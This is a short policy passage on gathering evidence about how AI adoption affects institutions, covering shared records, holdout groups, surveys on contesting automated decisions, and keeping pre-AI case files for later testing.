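Several organisations already hold parts of the evidence. Statistics offices track wages and taxes, and national auditors can examine records across departments. Courts and ombudsmen know how often people win and how long cases take. AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use their systems, but also the strongest interest in what those records show, so outsiders need to be able to repeat their analyses. *Who's in Charge?* makes its rating instructions public, so other companies could apply the same test to their own chatbots.

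These records don't show how problems in one institution affect another. Researchers would need to know which banks, hospitals and government departments use the same AI model, and when each one adopted it. They could then check whether errors at those institutions rose together, and whether regulation weakened more often than it strengthened after a market drifted. They could also survey people about whether they had tried to get an automated decision changed, whether they had reached anyone with the power to change it, and how long it took.

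Governments could require large platforms and public agencies to keep long-term holdout groups, since few companies will volunteer to run part of their business without a profitable system. Institutions can start surveys and holdout groups at any time, but they can't recover older records once they delete them. A benefits office that keeps a few thousand case files from before it used AI, along with the reasons officials gave for their decisions, could use them to test its software ten years later.
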